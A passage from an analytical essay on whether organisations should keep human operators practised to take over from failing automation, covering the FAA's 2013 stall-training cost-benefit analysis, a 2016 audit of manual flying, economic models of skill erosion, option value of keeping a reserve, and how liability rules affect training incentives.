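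The scores are judgements made with hindsight, and the FAA stated some more firmly than others. It wrote that the training would "likely" have mitigated the Colgan accident, but only that it "may" have prevented or mitigated USAir 427, where the pilots faced a mechanical fault. American 587 is unusual because part of the expected benefit comes from replacing simulator training that may have misled the first officer. The rule requires instructors to learn where the simulator stops behaving like a real aircraft.

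### The break-even point

Dividing the costs by the forecast benefit gives the share of the benefit that has to appear for the rule to pay:

$274.1m / $689m = 40 percent

$353.7m / $689m = 51 percent

The invented organisation's margin is similar, since it expects a $2 million refresher to bring in $4 million a year. To cover its cost, the airlines' training has to prevent 30 to 39 deaths in ten years, fewer than died in the Colgan crash. That is 11 to 14 percent of the losses between 1988 and 2009, counting only deaths.

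Discounting later years makes little difference to this comparison. The FAA calculated present values at 3 and 7 percent a year. If costs and benefits were both spread evenly over the decade, discounting to 2012 at 7 percent would reduce the benefit to about $320 million and the costs by the same proportion. Discounting reduces benefits that build up gradually a little more than costs that start at once.

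The forecast depends far more on a few crashes. American 587 and USAir 427 account for 397 of the 601 deaths. The table shows how the benefit changes if some accidents are excluded, assuming that each contributes in proportion to its deaths. The FAA's actual scores differed between accidents, so the figures are rough.

| Accidents counted | Deaths | Forecast benefit |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 601 | $689m |
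| All except USAir 427 | 469 | $538m |
| All except American 587 | 336 | $385m |
| All except both | 204 | $234m |

The rule still passes the cost-benefit test if either accident is left out, but if both are left out, its benefits don't cover even the lowest cost estimate. Anyone who doubts that an hour in a simulator would have helped the USAir crew, and who thinks American could have fixed its own training course without a federal rule, therefore has reason to doubt the whole result.

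The $689 million also includes benefits from parts of the rule that take hardly any time. In 2006 a Comair crew in Lexington, Kentucky, took off from the wrong runway, which was too short, and 49 people died. The FAA expected runway training to prevent accidents of this kind, but it fitted the training into existing exercises and counted no extra minutes for it. On the same rough basis, leaving out the Comair crash lowers the benefit to about $633 million and barely changes the cost. The benefits of stall and upset training still exceed its cost, by a slightly smaller margin than in the headline figures.

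A favourable total also does not show that pilots train at the right interval. Captains had recurrent training every six months and first officers every 12. The FAA considered letting captains at small airlines train every 12 months, which would have saved money, but rejected the idea because less frequent training was contrary to the purpose of improving safety. That reason would rule out any longer interval, however small the loss of skill. Comparing the saving with the skill lost would have been more informative.

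### The airlines' objections

Many of the airlines' comments concerned a broader proposal from 2011, which the FAA cut back before issuing the final rule. Some of the arguments apply to both versions.

Southwest argued that too few accidents were relevant. The proposal had cited 28 Safety Board recommendations that followed 178 accidents. The airline counted "no more than 4" that involved what pilots did in flight, and said the Board had not named inadequate training as the probable cause of any of the four. The FAA replied that the recommendations were only one input to the scoring and that it had done a new analysis for the final rule.

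Southwest's figure therefore cannot simply replace the 11 accidents behind the final rule. Still, as an illustration, if four of 11 equally costly accidents counted, the benefit would be $251 million, just short of the lowest cost estimate. If five counted, it would be $313 million, close to the middle of the cost range. But the accidents were far from equally costly, so which ones count matters more than how many. If the four were American 587, USAir 427, Colgan and Comair, which together killed 496 people, the benefit would be about $569 million.

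Several airlines objected to the 22-year period because flying had become much safer, and wanted the FAA to use only the last ten years. The agency tried this, and the benefit rose by about 17 percent, to roughly $806 million. Most of the increase probably comes from one crash. American 587 happened in 2001, so a ten-year period divides its 265 deaths by ten instead of 22. A period starting in 2002 would have left it out. An average dominated by one event is unstable, so the result is little evidence of whether flying was getting safer.

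The airlines also wanted the FAA to account for safety improvements they had already made, such as terrain warnings and programmes that analyse data from ordinary flights. The FAA answered that US airlines still had 26 major accidents between 2001 and 2010. The airlines had the stronger argument, because a forecast based on old accidents requires knowing how much of the risk from 1988 remained, and the FAA's figure shows only that the risk had not disappeared.

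On costs, airlines and pilots' unions complained that the FAA had underestimated how long the exercises take. The agency had timed an earlier set of tasks in a simulator in 2009. In 2012 it timed the final set in an Airbus A330 simulator, using two of its own pilots who were current and qualified on that aircraft. One well-prepared crew is a small sample, and pilots who can already do a manoeuvre finish sooner than those who have to repeat it until they can. The airlines were probably right that some crews would need longer, though the FAA's range of 30 to 45 minutes allows for some variation.

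The airlines also objected that simulators are booked in four-hour blocks, whereas the FAA had calculated their cost by the hour. The agency replied that the industry did not have to book in such blocks, and that airlines had five years to change their schedules, renegotiate with training companies and adjust agreements with their pilots.

Those blocks could cost much more than anything in the price tests. At $500 an hour, simulator time would have to increase about fivefold for the total cost to reach $689 million. An airline that booked a whole extra block for 45 minutes of training would pay for 5.3 times the hours it used, or eight times for 30 minutes. If every airline did that for every session and wasted the rest, the rule could lose money. That case is extreme, because most airlines could rearrange an existing session or fill the spare hours with other training. The FAA's result therefore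 depends more on flexible scheduling than on the rental price.

The agency also added the cost of an extra day's travel for each pilot, and the benefits were still larger than the costs. None of these tests changes the scores for how well training would have worked, which are the weakest figures in the calculation. The break-even range is a better guide here because it shows that the rule would roughly break even if the average score were halved.

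### Whether accidents since 2019 can confirm the forecast

Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, but even a large benefit would be hard to detect by comparing accidents before and after that date. Suppose that relevant accidents would otherwise have continued at 11 in 22 years, or five a decade, and that training prevents 28 percent of them. The expected number would then fall to 3.6 a decade. The chance of seeing three or fewer in a decade would be 52 percent if the training worked as forecast and 27 percent if it did nothing. Even if the earlier rate were known exactly and nothing else changed, it would take about 180 years of data to have an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

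Other things did change. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) had already required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. The Federal Register's *Pilot Professional Development* (2020) covers a later rule on leadership and mentoring training for captains. Airlines were also introducing formal systems for managing safety risks. The new training also has no sharp starting date, because the FAA encouraged airlines to begin it early.

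A run of years without a stall accident, or a single bad crash, is therefore weak evidence about whether the forecast was right. The FAA could have run a better test while only some airlines had adopted the training. It could have given pilots from airlines with and without the training the same unannounced stall in a simulator and compared how many recovered. Other differences between the airlines might have affected the results, but the test would have measured the recovery gain directly, and the FAA would not have had to wait for crashes.

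### The 2016 audit of manual flying

The government audit of manual flying that Gan and Gan cite is the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016). It drew on visits to nine airlines chosen at random from 81.

Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation does the flying 90 percent of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported this figure. Two airlines discouraged flying by hand in normal conditions. One allowed it only in "low-threat" surroundings, and its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such surroundings. None of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how long pilots had to fly manually. A pilot who tested others on the FAA's behalf said most "turn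 on the autopilot as soon as they can" during an evaluation, to avoid mistakes.

The auditors also cited a 2010 study for the Flight Safety Foundation, in which 30 experienced airline pilots flew using only basic instruments. They needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet the FAA's standard, but averaged 3.2 on take-offs and 2.4 on holding patterns. Yet 80 percent had said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The low scores support the FAA's forecast because they show room for training to help, but they also make it less obvious that 30 to 45 minutes of training is enough.

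The auditors also cited a less encouraging NASA study from 2013, which gave pilots abnormal events both in the predictable form airlines use for training and in a less predictable form. It found that the pilots' practised skills might not carry over well to real flights. If so, the analysts who scored the 11 accidents may have overrated the training, since a crew that can recover from an announced stall may still respond badly to an unexpected one.

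The 2013 rule puts less emphasis on noticing a problem than on recovering from it. As the recovery chain showed, better handling is of limited use to a crew that notices too late. The Colgan pilots failed to see their airspeed falling, and a 1994 Safety Board study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. Only five of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. The rule requires airlines to include monitoring in existing exercises, but not to assess how well each pilot does it.

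The auditors finished their work in November 2015, more than three years before the compliance deadline, so they examined the training that the rule was meant to improve and could not tell whether the rule succeeded. The FAA partly accepted one of their two recommendations, on monitoring. It offered to issue guidance on pilots' duties by January 2017 but declined to base training on metrics. It accepted the other, to set standards for judging whether pilots get enough practice at flying by hand, and cited the new exercises in the 2013 rule in response. In January 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General left both recommendations open, noting that the FAA had not explained how it knew those exercises would be enough.

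## Whether to keep, shrink or drop the reserve as automation improves

The FAA estimated the value of its training from a fixed list of past accidents. An organisation whose automation keeps improving has to repeat the estimate, because a reserve that pays for itself today may not do so in five years.

Suppose the invented organisation's failure rate starts at 0.02 a year and falls by 15 percent every year, and nothing else in the calculation changes. After just over four years the rate drops below 0.01, and a yearly refresher round no longer covers its cost. Less frequent rounds remain worthwhile until about year eight, when the rate reaches about 0.0053. This threshold is higher than the 0.004 for a constant rate because failures become rarer while people are still benefiting from their last round. The organisation would therefore keep the full reserve for about four years, shrink it over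 the next four, and then drop it. If unneeded takeovers also caused harm, it would shrink and drop the reserve sooner.

Automation can become better at ordinary work without failing less often. Staff may also lose skill because the automation has improved. An organisation that drops its reserve may find it expensive to restore.

### Better output without fewer failures

The distinction that Singh and colleagues draw between capability and reliability matters here. In their model, capability, a, is the share of a standard workload that the AI completes correctly when it works, and π is the probability that it fails. A worker's skill, s, is the share that the worker would complete unaided, and it is lower than a. The firm chooses h, the extent to which it involves the worker. Output is then:

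when the AI works: a − k × h × (a − s)

when the AI fails: s

where k measures how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. This involvement costs output today but affects the worker's skill in the next period, which is:

**s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (a − s)**

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. Skill holds steady when the square bracket is zero, which gives h = γ / (φπ + γ), the same formula as in *The Institutional Window*. As failures become rarer, people need more practice to stay at the same level.

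That result depends on Singh and colleagues' assumption that people need both a working AI to learn from and occasional failures to practise on. Their general formula also covers other kinds of learning. If people learned only from cases in which the AI worked, they would need the same practice however reliable the AI became.

The firm doesn't have to keep skill steady, though, and can let it decline to whatever level is worth paying for. The model has two periods. In the second, the firm has no future to prepare for, so it leaves all the work to the AI. Extra skill then earns money only if the AI fails. Against this, the firm has to pay skilled workers more and give up output while they practise. The skill it aims for, s*, satisfies:

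**W′(s*) = V × [π₂ − k / (β(φπ₁ + γ))]**

where W′ is the extra wage for an extra unit of skill, V is the revenue from completing the whole workload, β is the weight the firm puts on the second period, and π₁ and π₂ are the failure probabilities in the two periods.

Greater future reliability lowers π₂, which reduces the amount of skill worth keeping. Greater future capability doesn't change that amount, because the AI's output when it works doesn't depend on how good the fallback is. Present capability has no effect either, but the reason is less convincing. When the gap between the worker and the AI is wider, more output is lost during practice, but the model also assumes that people learn faster in exact proportion to that gap, so the two effects cancel.

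A small improvement in reliability can sharply reduce the target skill. In Singh and colleagues' illustrative example, the AI's present capability is 0.5 and its future failure probability is 35 percent, so the formula gives a target skill of 0.25. If the failure probability were 30 percent, the target would be only 0.08, and the firm would give nobody any practice because even idle workers would stay above the target. The drop is steep because wages in this example rise almost in proportion to skill, which leaves little to stop the firm moving from a high target to a low one.

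For the invented organisation, an upgrade that produces more each day but fails as often as before leaves the reserve's expected benefit at $4 million. The upgrade can still make practice on the real process more expensive. If the gap between automated and manual output doubled, the refresher round would cost $2.4 million and the break-even rate would rise from 0.01 to 0.012. An upgrade that halved the failure rate would halve the benefit. A manager who is told only that the new system is "20 percent better" therefore can't tell whether the reserve has become less valuable.

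### A better checker and a weaker reserve

In Gan and Gan's model, by contrast, a more capable machine reduces the amount of skill worth keeping, because reviewers use their skill every day as well as when the checker fails.

The model adds up the evidence from three sources: what anyone could see without special training, what human skill contributes and what the checker contributes. If reviewers wrongly flag 5 percent of sound work, then:

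**share of errors caught = Φ(√(0.25 + human skill + checker) − 1.645)**

where Φ converts a score into a probability under the normal curve, 0.25 is the untrained evidence, and the checker's contribution is zero when it is out of action. The table shows three organisations after a long period in which the checker has worked.

| Checker's contribution | Human skill kept | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
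|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

People with no special training who gain one unit of skill catch about 11 more errors in every 100 when working alongside the weakest checker, but only about 0.25 more alongside the best. They would catch 17 more if the checker were out of action, but that happens only a fifth of the time. The organisation with the best checker therefore drops routine practice but still pays for a little training, because the first hours cost little. It starts rebuilding people's skill as soon as the checker fails.

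This organisation is better off on average despite its weak reserve. Suppose 1,000 errors arrive over a long period, 800 while the checker is working and 200 while it is not. Based on Gan and Gan's simulated averages, an organisation with the best checker misses about 5 of the 800 and 83 of the 200, or 88 in all. An organisation with the weakest checker misses about 104 and 46, or 150 in all, and also spends more on practice. The best checker cuts the total cost of errors and upkeep per period from 1.835 to 0.701 in the model's units.

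The comparison assumes that an error does the same damage whenever it occurs. If skill levels stayed the same but each missed error during an interruption did more than about 2.7 times the usual damage, the organisation with the best checker would suffer more harm from missed errors. This is plausible where the checker's absence also means that nobody catches the error later. An organisation that expected this would keep more skill, so the danger is in wrongly assuming equal damage when planning. The same applies if errors become more frequent during interruptions, perhaps because a change to the system both disables the checker and introduces faults.

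The length of interruptions matters as well as their total. Suppose the checker is out of action 20 percent of the time. If each period's state were independent of the last, the first unit of skill would be worth 2.46 whether or not the checker was working. In the main example, where interruptions tend to last, it is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The value is lower while the checker works because long working spells weaken the reason to stay ready, and higher after a failure because a long interruption leaves time to rebuild and use the skill. An annual availability figure is therefore little help in deciding how much practice to keep.

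More capable automation weakens the case for practice if people review its output as well as stepping in when it fails, because their skill loses part of its value as that output improves. If they only stand by and act when the automation fails, as in the model by Singh and colleagues, its everyday quality doesn't affect that case. The operators in the invented organisation mainly stand by, so they fit that model. Software engineers who review AI-written code and repair it when it fails do both.

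Even among reviewers, people and machines can make each other more useful, for example when it takes an expert to interpret a good checker's output. In Gan and Gan's model, this can happen when the organisation allows very few false alarms and the checker is weak. But a better checker still reduces investment in skill whenever the checker and untrained evidence together catch at least half of the errors.

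No experiment has yet confirmed that better checkers weaken reserves in this way. Gan and Gan propose one in which teams receive a checking tool in random order, and researchers regularly remove it to test how many errors people find unaided. Randomly assigning extra training as well would show whether lost practice caused any decline. The tests would have to be large, because a single test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases could not reliably detect one period's loss of skill.

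### The price of a readiness floor

An organisation can set a readiness floor to guarantee a level of performance when the checker fails, which a low expected cost alone does not do. Gan and Gan calculate how much the expected cost rises if the organisation must always keep enough skill to catch half of the errors without the checker. With the two weaker checkers, the floor adds nothing because the organisation already keeps that much skill. With the best checker, it adds 0.106 to a cost of 0.701, or about 15 percent.

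That 15 percent is the net loss after accounting for the errors that the extra skill would catch, so an organisation would have reason to accept it only if it distrusted the model's probabilities.

The floor is also a poor reason to refuse better automation. The best checker with the floor has a total cost of 0.807, which is below the middle checker's 1.203 and less than half the weakest checker's cost. An organisation could upgrade, spend part of the saving on practice, and have both lower costs and greater readiness.

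For the invented organisation, the cost of keeping yearly rounds as a minimum depends on the failure rate. At 0.02 a year, the minimum costs nothing extra because the rounds are worth running anyway. At 0.005, the rounds are worth $1 million a year but cost $2 million, so the minimum costs $1 million a year. At 0.001, it costs $1.8 million. This cost keeps rising as the automation improves, but it can't exceed the $2 million spent on the rounds plus any harm from unneeded takeovers.

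An organisation can also meet a floor without more practice. If the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on a fifth of sound work, as in the earlier example, its detection would rise to 50.6 percent, just enough to meet the floor without extra training. It would then have to delay or recheck a lot of good work, which may be tolerable for a few days in software but impossible in a control room. It could also suspend the service or keep a second checker that does not fail along with the first.

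### The augmentation trap

In *The Augmentation Trap*, Caosun and Aral (2026) describe a different way better tools can leave people worse off. In their model, a decision maker chooses how much a worker uses AI. Greater use raises output immediately but erodes the worker's skill, which settles at a fraction 1 − u of its full level if AI use is u. Because the gains come first, even a decision maker who foresees the loss of skill may accept it and end up with lower output than before, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss.

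In their equations, with one set of illustrative values, a worker who discounts the future at 10 percent a year chooses a usage level of 0.17. Output jumps by 13 percent on adoption, falls back to its original level after about five years, and settles 4 percent below that level. The worker accepts this because, at that discount rate, the early gains outweigh the later losses.

Steady-state loss can become the augmentation trap when someone other than the worker decides how much the worker uses AI. In Caosun and Aral's example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 instead of 0.86. If their incentives differ enough, the worker is worse off over a lifetime than if AI had never arrived. Workers who choose their own level of use never fall into the trap, because they could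 always choose not to use AI.

In this model, skill is valuable for what it adds to everyday output, and the output equation includes no chance that the AI fails. The model's conclusions therefore do not show that an organisation needs a takeover reserve. In the trap, output eventually falls, so a firm that kept good records could notice, whereas Gan and Gan's organisation has better results than ever until the checker stops. Better incentives can end the trap, but they would not change the result for that organisation, which already bears the full harm from every missed error.

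### Whom to keep in practice

An organisation that shrinks its reserve has to decide who stays in it. In the single-firm model by Singh and colleagues, where workers can't move to another employer, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled workers, because they have the most to learn and extra skill raises their wages least. In the illustrative example, workers with skill below about 0.22 get as much practice as possible, those between 0.22 and 0.29 get enough to reach the target, and the rest get none.

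This advice suits a workplace where, as the model assumes, everyone has to cover their own tasks when the AI fails. A takeover reserve can often rely on a few people to cover for the others, so it may be cheaper to train only the best operators. If the invented organisation trained 100 of its operators instead of all 400, a yearly round would cost $1.1 million, including the simulator, which costs the same however many people train. With about four people for each seat, 25 practised operators would be on duty at any time. If they recovered from as many failures as the full group, the break-even failure rate would drop to 0.0055. At a failure rate of 0.008, the organisation would gain $0.5 million a year, whereas training all 400 would lose it $0.4 million.

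Staff may also split into a group that keeps its skill and a group that loses it. Caosun and Aral show that this can happen when a tool helps weaker workers more than strong ones. Weaker workers rely on it, lose skill and then rely on it more, while strong workers gain little from it and so keep practising. In one example, people who start below a third of full skill end up with none, and those who start above that level end up with full skill. An organisation that tests its staff individually may therefore find that some of them already form a small reserve, which it could not see from the team's average score.

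Relying on those people is risky if nobody with their skill will replace them when they retire. Colleagues who have always used the tool may never have learned the skill that a refresher is meant to restore.

### Why a promise to retrain is not a reserve

When a reserve looks expensive, a tempting compromise is to let practice lapse and promise to resume training if something goes wrong. Gan and Gan show what this leaves out. In their example of 10 percent decay per period and a four-period training delay, staff have to make the present decision and the next three with the skill they already have. If they start at the required level of 1, they fall to 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which is why they need 37 percent more at the outset:

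1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

In the detection model, a team that could catch exactly half the errors at the start would catch about 41 percent by the fourth decision. The extra skill a team needs at the start grows quickly with the delay before training helps. If that delay were 12 periods, the team would need to start with 3.2 times the required skill, which may be more than anyone can reach.

Training already under way counts as part of the reserve, but a budget for hiring trainees in an emergency does not. If 0.1 units of new skill arrive every period, they exactly replace what a team at level 1 loses, so the team needs no extra stock. A team also needs less stock if doing the task by hand during the interruption restores skill, or if the interruption ends before the training would have helped.

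The rule matters most for interruptions that last weeks or months. An operator who has to take over a failing process has minutes or hours, so training that starts after the failure comes too late to help with it. The delay matters to the invented organisation if it drops its reserve, learns that failures are more common than it thought, and has to manage without practised people while it rebuilds.

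### Rebuilding lost expertise

In the 2000s, for the first time since its first nuclear submarine, the US Navy was not designing another. RAND's *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007) compares the cost and delay of letting the design teams' expertise erode with those of maintaining it. It recommends that the Navy consider starting the next design early and stretching it out to give designers real work during the gap. DefenceTalk quotes John Schank, the study's lead author, as saying that rebuilding the skills later would cost more than keeping some designers and engineers at work.

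RAND had given Britain similar advice two years earlier. *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base, Volume 1* (Schank, Riposo and colleagues, 2005) recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep a core of designers, engineers and draughtsmen when demand was low.

These conclusions do not apply directly to a takeover reserve, because the Navy expected to design another submarine. An organisation that is sure to need a skill again only has to compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of rebuilding it, but the invented organisation may never need its reserve. Keeping the reserve for ten years costs $20 million. Even if rebuilding it cost $30 million, keeping it would have the lower expected cost only if the chance of needing it at the end of that time were above two-thirds. The reserve's benefit during the ten years is a further reason to keep it, and a design team provides no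 such benefit between designs.

RAND's remedy, which is to stretch out a real project so that people get practice on work that somebody wants done, applies to automation better than its calculations do. An organisation could similarly schedule maintenance or the commissioning of new equipment so that its operators regularly run the process by hand when the automation would have been off anyway.

A design team also needs people who can teach. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. Juniors become senior only by practising on work that the AI does not cover, and that work shrinks as the AI improves. In the baseline simulation, output does not fall until 2032 and is only 1.5 percent lower by 2035. The firm's capacity for work the AI can't do falls much further, by between 41 and 79 percent over 2035 to 2050, and so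 does its ability to rebuild expertise after a shock. The dates depend on an assumed pace of adoption, so they should not be taken as forecasts. The order of events is more believable. A firm's output can hold up for years after it has stopped producing the people who would rebuild its expertise.

There is little direct evidence on what happens to people's skills after an organisation withdraws an AI system. In *AI Debris*, a conceptual paper, Frimpong (2026) argues that managers often assume skills will return on their own, but may find they have too few skilled staff and little confidence in human judgement. One of the paper's two cases is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after it penalised women. Frimpong found no independently verified account of what happened to recruiters' judgement afterwards.

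Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models a population in which people copy colleagues who do better. Expert work without AI is worth 1, and experts take up AI only if work done with it is worth more than that. But once everyone has lost their skill, in the main example they return to independent work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below 0.32, because anyone who tries working alone starts out unskilled and usually gives up before becoming good enough for others to copy. When AI-assisted work is worth between 0.32 and 1, a population of either experts or AI users stays as it is. A temporary rise in the benefit of AI, such as a period of low prices, can therefore leave people relying on it after the benefit has gone.

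The point of return depends on how fast people relearn a skill, not on how fast they lose it. Doubling the relearning speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49. Unlike Lambiotte's imitators, an employer can order retraining and pay for the unproductive months, so an organisation would be less stuck than these figures imply. But relearning speed is still the quantity to measure before dropping a reserve. The organisation could measure it by retraining a few operators who have been out of practice for years and recording how long they take to reach the required standard.

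### The option value of waiting

If a reserve is hard to rebuild, keeping it has a benefit that the yearly calculation omits. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Developing a wild area destroys it for good, while preserving it allows development later. If people will later learn more about the area's value, even a risk-neutral decision maker should be more reluctant to develop it than expected values alone would justify. This extra benefit of keeping the choice open is called the option value of waiting.

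Suppose the invented organisation thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its new automation fails 0.03 times a year and an 80 percent chance that it fails 0.002 times. The mean is 0.0076. With g × L at $200 million, and leaving out harm from unneeded takeovers:

net yearly value = 0.0076 × $200m − $2m = −$0.48m

On this calculation, the organisation should drop the reserve. But the reserve would be worth $4 million a year after costs at the higher rate, and would lose $1.6 million a year at the lower rate. Suppose the organisation will learn the true rate after five years and then use the process for 15 more. It can compare two plans, without discounting.

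If it keeps the reserve, it loses an expected 5 × $0.48 million, or $2.4 million, while it waits. If the rate turns out to be high, it carries on and gains 15 × $4 million, or $60 million. If the rate is low, it stops. The expected value is:

0.2 × $60m − $2.4m = $9.6m

If it drops the reserve now, it saves the $2.4 million but has to pay a rebuilding cost, R, if the rate proves to be high. The expected value is:

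0.2 × ($60m − R) = $12m − 0.2R

The first plan is better if R is more than $12 million. So a reserve that loses money every year on average can still be worth keeping. If rebuilding were impossible or cost more than $60 million, dropping the reserve would be worth nothing and keeping it would be worth the full $9.6 million. Discounting at 5 percent a year would raise the threshold only to about $13 million.

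The cost of rebuilding the reserve includes the losses incurred until it is ready. At the rates used earlier, a five-day course for all 400 operators would cost about $6.8 million, and each year without a reserve at the higher failure rate would add $4 million in losses. The organisation should drop the reserve now if it could rebuild it in a year, for a total of about $10.8 million, but keep it if rebuilding would take two years, for a total of about $14.8 million.

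The decision also depends on how soon the organisation learns the truth. Each year of waiting loses it an expected $0.48 million and raises the rebuilding cost needed to justify keeping the reserve by $2.4 million. If it will know in one year, that threshold is $2.4 million. If it will not know for more than 12.5 years, no rebuilding cost is high enough, because too little time would remain to use the answer.

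If the organisation will learn nothing, keeping the reserve has no option value. In year five, its beliefs would be unchanged and the expected loss would still be $0.48 million a year, which adds up to $9.6 million if it keeps the reserve for all 20 years. People who argue for keeping a reserve "until we know more" therefore have to say what they expect to learn and when.

Watching the process rarely reveals enough about its failure rate. Even at the higher rate, a single plant has an 86 percent chance of running for five years without a failure, so five clean years would lower the probability the organisation assigns to that rate only from 20 to 18 percent. If the organisation had no other source of information, keeping the reserve for five years would lose about $0.9 million on average, even if rebuilding were impossible. Sharing records with nine similar plants would make the same plan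 worth about $5.1 million, provided that the plants fail independently. Faster ways to learn include testing whether the main system and its backup share faults, and replaying near misses in a simulator.

The organisation could also shrink the reserve to a core, as RAND advised Britain's Ministry of Defence to do with submarine designers. Suppose $0.2 million a year pays for a few instructors, up-to-date exercises and working manual controls, and this cuts the cost of rebuilding from $20 million to $5 million, including delays. To be cautious, assume the core doesn't recover from any failures itself.

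| Choice for the first five years | Expected loss while waiting | Expected rebuilding cost | Expected value over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the whole reserve | $2.4m | $0 | $9.6m |
| Keep a core | $1.0m | $1.0m | $10.0m |
| Drop everything | $0 | $4.0m | $8.0m |

Keeping the core is slightly better than keeping the full reserve and clearly better than keeping nothing. Its advantage disappears if the core is no more than a promise to retrain operators later, so the organisation should test whether the core can bring a small group of lapsed operators up to standard.

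An organisation with the same automation and the same beliefs, but no existing reserve, should make the opposite decision and hold off training operators. If it started now, it would pay the set-up cost for certain and then lose $0.48 million a year while it waited to learn whether the reserve was worthwhile. If it holds off, it pays the set-up cost only in the one case in five where the reserve proves worthwhile. Money spent on creating a reserve is also hard to recover, so the option value favours waiting.

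## Who pays for the reserve and who benefits

An organisation can get every number in the calculation right and still drop a reserve that is worth keeping, because much of the loss may fall on other people. Suppose the invented organisation bears only 30 percent of its $500 million loss, and that workers' families, neighbours, customers and insurers bear the rest. The value of a yearly refresher round then divides as follows:

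organisation: 0.02 × 0.4 × $150m − $2m = $1.2m − $2m = −$0.8m a year

everyone else: 0.02 × 0.4 × $350m = $2.8m a year

total: $2m a year

If the organisation drops the round, it gains $0.8 million a year and everyone else loses $2.8 million. The organisation's break-even rate is one failure every 30 years, while society's is still one a century.

An organisation could plausibly bear 30 percent of the loss. In the earlier breakdown, damage and lost production came to $216 million and deaths made up the rest. An organisation that paid nothing for the deaths and had insurance for $66 million of the damage would bear $150 million. It might still consider a training round every four and a half years, which would leave it about $0.15 million a year better off than no training. But its share of the harm from unneeded takeovers would be about the same amount, cancelling the gain.

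Gan and Gan found the same effect in their model. An organisation bearing 30 percent of the harm catches 23 percent of errors when its checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one bearing all of it. An organisation never invests in skill if its share of the harm is below 6.1 percent when each period's interruption is independent of the last, or below 3.4 percent when interruptions tend to persist.

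### Losses larger than the organisation's assets

Liability law can make the organisation compensate the people it harms, but it cannot collect money the organisation does not have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 treats liability for $100,000 the same as liability for $30,000, because either would take everything. An electricity company with $100 million might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses and spend too little on its safety.

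The effect depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an organisation pays whenever it causes harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table shows the invented organisation under each rule and under compulsory insurance. It assumes that other people bear the whole $500 million loss, that practised staff recover from 45 percent of failures and unpractised staff from 5 percent, and that insurers charge exactly the expected loss.

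| Rule | Expected yearly payment without refresher | With refresher | Saving | Worth $2m? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, assets of at least $500m | $9.5m | $5.5m | $4m | Yes |
| Strict liability, assets of $150m | $2.85m | $1.65m | $1.2m | No |
| Negligence, assets of $150m | $2.85m | $0 | $2.85m | Yes |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer checks training | $9.5m | $5.5m | $4m | Yes |
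| Compulsory full insurance, insurer cannot check | $9.5m | $9.5m | $0 | No |

A negligence rule works better here than strict liability because an organisation that keeps up the refresher is not liable, even for failures its staff do not recover from. Shavell showed that this gives organisations with limited assets a stronger reason to take care. Under negligence, the hypothetical organisation would pay for the refresher if it had more than about $105 million in assets, compared with $250 million under strict liability.

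That advantage depends on courts knowing how much practice is enough and whether the operators did it. If a court accepted attendance records as proof of care, a worthless course would protect the organisation from liability as well as a good one. A negligence rule also leaves victims uncompensated when the organisation has taken proper care, so the organisation may run a dangerous process that would not be worthwhile if it had to pay for all the harm.

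Compulsory insurance can remove the effect of limited assets, but only if the insurer observes how careful its customer is. Shavell used the training of nuclear operators as an example of care that an insurer might not be able to judge. If a company worth $200 million must buy a $1 billion policy and the premium doesn't depend on training, the company loses its financial reason to train its operators. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million at stake.

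Few organisations in this position would buy full cover voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium on losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Regulators could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell pointed out that this would exclude firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for an actual accident. Making a parent company liable may work better if it has enough money and can control what its subsidiary does.

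Limited assets also change which precautions an organisation prefers. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that insolvent injurers may prefer to make accidents less likely rather than less harmful, because victims bear part of the harm. Suppose practised operators could not prevent a $500 million loss but could cut it to $200 million. An organisation with $150 million would lose everything either way, so it would pay nothing for that $300 million reduction. It would value practice more if it sometimes prevented the loss entirely, as in the invented case.

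### Skills that workers can take elsewhere

Even an organisation that bears the whole loss may hesitate to train people who can leave. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, explained why this applies to general training, which is also useful to other employers. A machinist trained in the army, for example, can work for steel or aircraft firms. If training raises a worker's output equally everywhere, competing employers raise the worker's wage by the same amount, and the firm that provided the training gets none of the return. Firms will therefore provide general training only if workers pay for it by accepting lower wages while they learn.

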